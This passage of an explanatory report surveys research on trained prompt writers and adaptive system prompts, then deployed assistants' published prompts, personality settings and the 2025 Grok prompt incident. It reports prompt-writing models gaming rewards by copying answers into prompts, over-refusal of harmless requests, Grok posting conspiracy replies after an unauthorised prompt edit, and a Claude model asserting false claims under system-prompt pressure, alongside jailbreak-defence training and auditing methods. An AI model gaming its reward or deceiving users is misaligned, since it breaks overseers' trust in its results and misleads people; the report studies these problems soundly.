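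In one test of hidden preferences, five named users each wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and neither model was given these lengths. The reward was highest when the length was exactly right. After training, the system scored 0.94 out of 1, while GEPA and a method that builds a profile of each user scored barely higher than using no advice. With 100 users, the score was 0.62 without advice and 0.85 with it. A single prompt that listed every user's true preference reached only 0.63, because the answering model had to find the right entry and then write to that length.

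This is an advantage of choosing a prompt for each question, but it may not require a trained writer once the preferences are known. A simple program could look up the user's name and insert only that user's line into the prompt. Asawa and colleagues compared their writer with the full list, but not with such a program. Unlike such a program, the writer learned the preferences from the scores alone.

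Training a Qwen2.5-7B model to write prompts for GPT-4o mini brought no significant gain on MATH500, where the writer had nothing to discover. Retraining the answering model works better than training a writer, when a developer can do it. On Kalamang, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.2 by itself, 39.0 with prompts from a trained 3-billion-parameter writer, and 42.4 when it was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

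In the simplest version, each question requires one extra call to a small model. The tax version also doubles the calls to the answering model. Training on 200 questions for 20 passes, with eight attempts at each question per pass, takes 32,000 calls, which would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so the researchers trained with cheaper models first. They also tried letting the answering model request advice only when needed, which would have saved calls, but frontier models hardly ever requested it.

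### A small model that questions a larger one

In the system that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-R1*, describe, the prompt writer also gives the final answer. Qwen3-4B explains the question to a larger model, reads the reply, and sends a follow-up request to refine or check it. After at most five turns it answers the user itself. Training changes only Qwen3-4B. Its reward has two parts, a format score F of up to 1 and an answer score A, which measures the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the correct one:

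reward = A if F = 1, and F − 1 if F is less than 1

A badly formatted attempt therefore always earns less than zero, however good its answer.

With GPT-4o mini as the larger model, the system beat GPT-4o mini alone on all twelve datasets in the study. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on six of them. The first four contain factual questions, which often require the model to combine several facts, and the last two contain maths problems.

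| Dataset | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, step by step | Small model without the larger one | Both (Prompt-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.6 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| HotpotQA | 33.6 | 43.0 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| MusiQue | 14.1 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| PopQA | 25.8 | 28.1 | 8.6 | 28.1 |
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 84.4 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| DAPO Math | 18.8 | 20.3 | 25.0 | 26.6 |

Much of Prompt-R1's advantage on factual questions disappears when GPT-4o mini reasons step by step, leaving an average lead of 1.8 points on the first four datasets. Each dataset had 128 test questions, so each of the two averages has a standard error of about two points, and the lead could be due to chance.

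On maths the lead is larger, at 13 points and 6 points, but most of it comes from the small model, whose own answers improved with training. Without help from GPT-4o mini, it scored 95.3% on GSM8K and 25.0% on DAPO Math. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no larger model involved, also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.4% to 93.0% on GSM8K, though only to 3.9% on DAPO Math.

Prompt-R1 also uses the most computation of these systems. A question may need five calls to each model, and each call processes a longer conversation than the last. Liu and colleagues warn that an early mistake can spread through the later turns.

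### A system prompt made of vectors

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a system prompt by changing these vectors, without writing any words. A small network takes in the vectors of a fixed system prompt and of the user's message, and adjusts the system prompt's vectors to suit the message. The language model itself does not change.

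The aim is for the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The network learns from labelled examples of both, by minimising

L = w₁·L_refuse + w₂·L_comply + w₃·L_separate + w₄·L_preserve

The first term falls as a fixed refusal sentence becomes more likely after a harmful request, and the second falls as a helpful reply becomes more likely after a harmless one. The third helps to separate the two kinds of request in the model's internal activity. The fourth keeps the new vectors close to the developer's original prompt. The weights w₁ to w₄ set the balance between the terms. Unlike training an advice writer, training these vectors requires access to the answering model's weights, because the error signal has to pass back through them.

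Sharma and colleagues also trained a fixed set of vectors with the same losses, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a fixed prompt and one adapted to each question. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused on JailbreakBench.

| Model | Written prompt: harmful / harmless | Fixed vectors: harmful / harmless | Sysformer: harmful / harmless |
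|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33 / 7 | 40 / 7 | 93 / 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 57 | 90 / 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 30 | 100 / 30 | 97 / 3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 3 | 17 / 3 | 90 / 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 83 / 13 | 87 / 13 | 100 / 10 |

The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 41 percentage points with the written prompt, 47 with the fixed vectors and 83 with Sysformer. The test used only about 30 requests of each kind, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. Adapting the prompt had an obvious advantage here, because harmful and harmless requests call for opposite behaviour. The network may have learned little more than how to recognise harmful requests and switch refusal on. Nobody can check this by reading the prompt, because the vectors do not correspond to words.

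The first version of the network did little better than the baselines against jailbreaks. Adding six kinds of attack to the training data helped. In a wider test with 28 kinds of attack, 22 of them not in the training data, four models refused between 48% and 73% of the jailbreak attempts on average.

Sysformer adds almost no computation compared with fixed vectors, because the system prompt keeps its length and the network runs once for each question. But it also lets the user's message alter the system prompt, which the instruction hierarchy is supposed to protect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit this. A model that writes prompts in words has a similar weakness, because it also reads the user's message before writing.

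### One reusable prompt from ten graded attempts

All three systems do extra work for every question. In RLPE, Singhal and colleagues avoid this by training a model to write one prompt for a whole benchmark. MetaSPO also looks for a fixed prompt, but it runs a new search each time, while RLPE trains the writer to produce a good prompt at the first attempt. The training loop has four steps:

1. The answering model, gpt-oss-20b, attempts ten questions with a basic prompt.
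2. The writer, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the questions, the reasoning, the replies, the grades and the correct answers, and writes a system prompt and a template for the user's message.
3. The answering model tries the same ten questions again with the new prompt.
4. The share of correct answers is the writer's reward, and GRPO adjusts the writer's weights.

A badly formatted prompt earns −0.1. One run covers 12,800 prompts and takes 9 to 14 hours on five high-end graphics processors.

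The prompt-writing model could raise its reward by copying the ten correct answers into the prompt. Some of the training signal might come from such copying, but the test results do not, because the copied answers would be useless on the separate test questions.

To filter out training questions on which the prompt made no difference, Singhal and colleagues had the answering model attempt each one five or six times with prompts that had done well in early trials, and as often with weak ones. They kept a question only if

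share correct with strong prompts > share correct with weak prompts

This does not remove all the noise. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under every prompt, the strong prompts will still score higher over six runs each about 39% of the time. The researchers did not filter the test questions, so the filter cannot inflate the final scores.

The table shows gpt-oss-20b's percentage accuracy with prompts from different writers. Enigmata contains puzzles, BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains varied reasoning problems, and PlanBench contains problems in planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The first two rows were calculated from the published gains.

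| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B (RLPE) | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters wrote better prompts than two much larger frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. However, the Qwen model was trained for this task on each benchmark separately, while the larger models had no training for it.

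The advantage carried over only partly to other answering models. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points with the prompts that the Enigmata writer produced for it, and GPT-5 nano gained 1.2. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7 and Gemma 4 26B lost 3.4. The best of ten prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points, but the researchers picked it by its test score, so part of the gain is probably luck. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark that none of the writers had practised on, the trained writers' prompts scored 53.0% to 54.4%, compared with 55.4% for Claude Opus 5, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.5% for a GEPA search.

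Singhal and colleagues also had the models revise prompts. When they revised the untrained Qwen model's prompts for Enigmata, the trained writer raised accuracy by 9.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 and Claude Opus 5 by 2.0. The trained writer's revisions reached about 49.9%, slightly less than the 51.6% of the prompts it wrote from scratch, so it may have mostly replaced the old prompts with the kind it usually writes. When each model revised its own prompts, the gains were almost always below 3 points, so repeated self-revision looks like a poor substitute for training. The exception was the untrained Qwen model on PlanBench, which gained about 9 points from a weak start.

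### Instructions in the published prompts

The example prompt that Singhal and colleagues publish from RLPE's training has one line of persona, "You are an Advanced Reasoning Engine." The rest tells the model not to guess, to "trace every step explicitly", to check its result before answering, and to end with a line in a set format. These instructions may matter more than the persona, since they address specific faults, such as giving up early, while the persona is unrelated to the subject of the question. However, none of the experiments tests the prompt without its first line.

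These instructions may work mainly by making the model think for longer. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting and chose benchmarks on which a higher setting added roughly 10 to 15 points or more. RLPE's prompts added a similar amount, 16.8 points on Enigmata and 12.2 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, so a developer might get much of the benefit by raising the setting instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a large reasoning budget and lost accuracy with the prompts, which fits this explanation. But GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma also lost accuracy at their low settings, so longer reasoning cannot fully explain the results.

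The choice of strategy clearly mattered on PlanBench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often told the answering model to put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks, which always produces a valid but long plan. When the researchers switched to a version of the test that accepts only the shortest plan, accuracy fell by 23.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts, 20.3 with Claude Opus 5's and 15.9 with RLPE's. The researchers trained RLPE on the version that accepts any valid plan, but the scores in the table come from the stricter version.

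The models that Asawa and colleagues trained to write prompts give equally practical advice. For a user who liked ten-word reviews, the trained model advised using "about 8-10 words" and gave a sample sentence. Before training, its advice was based on a made-up preference for detailed analysis and suggested 500 to 600 words. For a coding problem, training changed the advice from a long general plan to one search command to run first. Prompt-R1's starting template contains no persona either, and instructs the small model to explain the question and then ask for refinements.

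A system that involves no training gives further evidence that a role is not the deciding factor. *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) generates one prompt per task by combining a role with other techniques, such as an emotional appeal and a method of reasoning. On the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, average accuracy rose from 23.9% to 28.0%. Almost two thirds of that gain came from counting objects, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. On recognising geometric shapes, it fell from 33.6% to 17.6%. Every prompt included a role, so having a role cannot explain why accuracy rose so much on some tasks and fell on others.

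### A model that writes its own system prompt

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the most direct form of the idea, in which one model learns to write its own system prompt for each question and then answers under it. The closest is *GPS* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025), which uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy learns to write a prompt for each question, and the other answers. Because the answering copy stays fixed, *GPS* avoids the problem seen in Prompt-R1, where training also improved the model's own answers.

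The writer can still solve the question itself and put the answer into the prompt. Batorski and Swoboda tried two remedies. In one, a third model checks each prompt and deducts a point from the reward if the prompt contains the answer. In the other, the training program sometimes tests a prompt on different questions from the same task, where a copied answer would be useless. The second remedy also pushes the writer towards general prompts, which partly defeats the purpose of writing one for each question.

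The researchers trained the prompt-writing model on maths, multiple-choice questions and programming, then tested it on other kinds of task. The table compares its results with those of a hand-written prompt and of PRL, the same group's earlier method, which trains a model to find one prompt for each dataset. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a human summary, and SARI compares a simplified sentence with the original and with human simplifications.

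| Prompt | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Simplified sentences (SARI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| GPS, answer check | 38.1 | 52.1 |
| GPS, tests on other questions | 40.0 | 48.1 |
| PRL, one prompt per dataset | 42.5 | 52.3 |

GPS did well given that its prompt-writing model was not trained on either task, but it did not beat a good fixed prompt. PRL was trained on the task itself, so the comparison does not show whether writing a prompt for each input helps. GPS also writes several prompts for each input and keeps the output that agrees best with the others. Selecting an output this way can improve results even when all the prompts are the same.

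The most important control in a direct test would be a copy of the model with the same training but no prompt-writing step. Both copies should get the same number of tokens per question. If the model writes a 150-token prompt and a 600-token answer, the control should have 750 tokens for its reasoning and answer. If the model votes over the answers from five prompts, the control should also vote over five answers. The test should also include a fixed prompt found through a thorough search.

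Another useful control is to swap prompts between questions of the same kind. Suppose a model answering tax questions scores 70% with no prompt, 74% with a prompt it wrote for a different tax question, and 75% with the prompt it wrote for the current one. Four of the five points gained then come from having a prompt written for tax questions, which a fixed prompt could supply, and only one comes from matching the prompt to the specific question.

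Researchers could also test the persona and the instructions separately. They could move the same text from the system prompt into the model's ordinary reasoning to see whether its placement matters. When one model both writes the prompt and answers the question, they still need to check whether the prompt contains the solution, because the model may have done its ordinary reasoning while writing the prompt.

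## Evidence from deployed assistants

The companies behind the best-known assistants mostly use simple methods to set behaviour. Staff write a fixed system prompt, users adjust the style, and software adds text under certain conditions. Neither Anthropic's published prompts nor OpenAI's help pages describe a model that picks its own persona for each question. Public products are weaker evidence than experiments because companies change many things at once and rarely publish comparisons, but the products show how system prompts work, and sometimes fail, in everyday use.

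### Published system prompts

In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic had begun publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the core prompt opens every conversation in the web, desktop and mobile apps. It supplies recent information and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Developers who build their own applications through Claude's API do not receive updates to this prompt.

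Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompt in English, contains the 9 November version. The prompt is mostly instructions, phrased as a description of a character called Claude, who has a warm tone, keeps answers brief and rarely swears. On financial and legal questions, Claude is to give people the facts they need to decide for themselves, avoid confident recommendations and mention that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser. A landlord who asks the Claude app about tax should therefore get almost the opposite of a tax adviser persona.

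Some of the rules apply only to certain questions. If someone asks about medicine for a child without giving the child's age or weight, Claude should ask for both. If it suspects that the user is a minor, it should keep the conversation suitable for young people. A fixed prompt can therefore produce different behaviour for different questions, but it includes the rules on children's medicine even when the conversation is about rent.

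The prompt stays the same until Anthropic updates it or releases another model. The June prompt for Claude Fable 5, on the Russian page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), prohibited bullet points in reports unless the user asked for them. The November prompt for Opus 5 allows lists whenever they make complicated content clearer. The June prompt also contains a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time.

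When developers publish their system prompts, outsiders can trace some of a model's behaviour to them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a new section on copyright. In one of its examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Fable 5.1 gave nearly the same reply and drew the axolotl. A skateboarding axolotl is such an unusual choice that the match is good evidence that the example shaped the answer.

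However, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison also asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

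Other companies disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts of their own hosted services, although anyone running their open models can write a new prompt. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had begun publishing its prompts after an incident in May 2025.

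### Settings that users choose

ChatGPT users can keep the default personality or choose one of six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Users can also write custom instructions and let ChatGPT save facts about them as memories. These settings can conflict. For example, a saved preference for serious replies may hide much of the Cynical personality.

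A new ChatGPT personality takes effect in all chats, including old ones. New custom instructions apply only to future conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Both settings stay the same from question to question unless the user changes them.

According to OpenAI's help page, a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. The page's sample answers mostly support this. All seven personalities answer yes when asked whether ants farm fungi. Their answers differ more on matters of judgement. When someone asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, Professional replies that they probably are, while Efficient replies that nobody can conclude anything without more data. These are single samples, so the difference could be chance, but a user who wanted only a change of tone might get different advice.

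The personality also does not carry over to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user asks for an email, a CV or computer code, the style is supposed to follow the request. A landlord who has chosen the Cynical personality should still get a polite reminder to send to a tenant. The effect is like a gate that switches the persona off for some tasks, but OpenAI does not explain on that page how it achieves this.

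### Text added during a conversation

Anthropic comes closer to choosing a prompt for each question with its reminders, which it can insert when a classifier detects certain content or another condition applies. The Opus 5 prompt lists six, including reminders for images, cybersecurity and long conversations. The long-conversation reminder goes at the end of the user's message and helps Claude keep to its instructions, which addresses the drift that laboratory tests have measured. Anthropic tells the model that reminders will never loosen its restrictions, so that it can distrust user text that poses as a reminder and tries to loosen them.

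The software can also change which model answers. When a user of Claude Fable 5 asks about certain sensitive topics, including some in cybersecurity, Opus 5 may reply instead. In the announcement that the prompt quotes, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests.

These systems do choose based on the request, but for safety rather than answer quality. Separate software makes the choice, not the model that replies. At xAI, the prompt depends on the product feature in use. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the company's published files as templates for different features, including the main chat assistant and search summaries.

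### Judgement where instructions run out

No set of prompts covers every situation, so companies also train models to act sensibly without specific instructions. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, a public document that it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, and that they should stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

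The revised document, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody foresaw. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from that person. The model should therefore consider how the user might react to more information or time to think, and raise such points where appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

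Mowshowitz reports that when a request is unclear, the model should try to cover the plausible meanings, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. For example, it could tell the landlord who moved abroad about a filing deadline but let the landlord decide what to do.

The document also limits how far a model should adapt on its own initiative. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules and that style should now follow people's preferences. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Under these rules, a model that chose its own persona could become more formal for a formal user, but could not take on the partisan views a user seemed to hold. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five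 core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

Unlike a prompted persona, trained judgement is part of the model's weights, so no person or program has to select a prompt for each question. The model can be gentle with one user and brisk with another without any text that names a role. This judgement is present in every application built on the model. Like other trained traits, it takes further training to change, and nobody can read it as they can read a prompt. The Model Spec can be read, but it describes the aim of the training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet that aim.

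Companies also disagree about how much of this judgement should come from character. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles for action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He criticises OpenAI for removing "love humanity" and "be curious" as though they were matters of style. He also finds that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to give much guidance on hard cases. OpenAI has promised to report results from its new training methods later, so the document is evidence of what the company wants, but not of how well the trained judgement works.

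### The Grok incident of May 2025

In May 2025, a system prompt change visibly altered the behaviour of a version of xAI's Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. According to a company statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the bot then posted many replies about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory, to people who had not asked about it.

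xAI did not disclose who had made the change. It said that the person had bypassed its review process for prompts, and it introduced new checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It also published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neowin calls this a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had published prompts nine months earlier.

The timing and xAI's explanation both suggest that the prompt caused the replies. The company could see both the old and new prompts, so its account is useful evidence, although it had an interest in presenting the problem as a breach of procedure. A stronger test would be to run the same saved posts through the same model with each prompt. If the subject came up in 1 of 1,000 replies with the old prompt and 300 of 1,000 with the new one, the prompt would be the only plausible cause.

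Without such a test, outsiders cannot tell which words mattered or whether another model would have reacted the same way. The incident also does not show how strongly prompts usually affect behaviour, because prompt changes that have no effect do not make the news. It has little bearing on expert personas, since an order to give a particular response specifies content, not a persona.

Grok's antisemitic posts in July are harder to interpret. xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts. Published prompts are of limited use if they differ from the ones in use, and Willison argued that xAI should update its public files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

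The other problem involved web searches. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI attributed both problems to the way the model reasoned and searched, but changed the prompts to reduce them, so a prompt can be used to correct a fault it did not cause.

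Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found that the models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in child safety. Anthropic reports that updates to its own app's system prompt largely dealt with these issues. Those updates do not apply to the API, so developers using it would have to write similar corrections themselves.

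### System prompts as a means of control

Neumann and colleagues group researchers' claims about system prompts under eight goals. Six concern the system's behaviour: matching people's values, making control accessible, adapting to different uses, improving performance, keeping behaviour stable and improving security. The other two concern the prompt itself: how to write and maintain it, and how to audit it. For every goal, they found some papers reporting success and others reporting problems. For example, many papers treat personas as a core use of system prompts, while others report that personas were brittle, barely changed the content of answers or had largely random effects.

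The review compares the claims in papers and does not repeat their experiments. The papers date from 2022 to 2025, and newer models follow system prompts better. The contradictions therefore show that results depend on the model and the setting, but they do not show how reliable the best current models are.

Neumann and colleagues are more worried about regulators who treat the text of a prompt as evidence of behaviour. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies selling language models to federal agencies disclose a system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks providers of the most advanced models to give the prompt to evaluators, which at least connects it to testing, but does not require providers to record versions or retest after a change. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", in which a prompt reads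 well but the system still behaves badly. They argue that more capable models would not remove this problem.

Greater obedience can also create a problem, because a model that reliably follows its system prompt is only as safe as the person or program that writes the prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. In some situations, it was more likely to follow system prompts that told it to assert claims that contradicted its own knowledge.

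### Inspecting fixed and changing prompts

A developer can read a fixed prompt in full before release, test it on thousands of questions and have a colleague approve every change. Neumann and colleagues recommend this kind of process, with pass marks set in advance, a record of each version and the reasons for it, and tests that include the other layers of instructions. This process could have stopped the Grok change of 14 May if nobody had been able to bypass it.

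Reading the prompt would not have been enough to foresee its effects in July, because a reviewer could easily have taken the line about political correctness for a request for bluntness. Even when reviewers can read all of a fixed prompt, they can test its effects on only a sample of the possible questions.

When a model writes a prompt for each question, the text is a matter of sampling too. A developer can read the instructions given to the writer and a selection of its prompts, but most of the prompts that users will receive do not exist before release. Suppose the writer produces a harmful prompt for one question in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 test questions reveal none is

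(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a developer would need about 30,000 test questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one. A service that answered a million questions a day would produce about a hundred harmful prompts in that time. A harmful line in a fixed prompt would affect far more conversations, but a reviewer would be much more likely to find it first.

The prompts may also be hard to judge. Some of the papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed found automatically generated prompts difficult to interpret, or warned that they can drift from the intended meaning. The plain instructions in the example prompts from trained writers would be easier to review.

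Picking from a list avoids much of this difficulty. If the bookkeeping app has ten prompts, the developer can read them all and test each on every kind of question, including the kinds the selector shouldn't use it for. The only remaining uncertainty is which prompt the selector will choose, and even its worst choice will be one that somebody has approved.

For prompts written on the spot, a developer has to rely more on checks during use. A second model could screen each prompt before the answering model receives it, though it would miss some bad ones. The developer should also log every prompt with the question, the answer and the versions of both models. If the landlord later complains about bad advice, the developer can rerun the question many times with the logged prompt, an empty one and a fixed one to see whether the prompt caused the problem. The log would contain details of the landlord's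 move and income, so it would need the same protection as the conversation.
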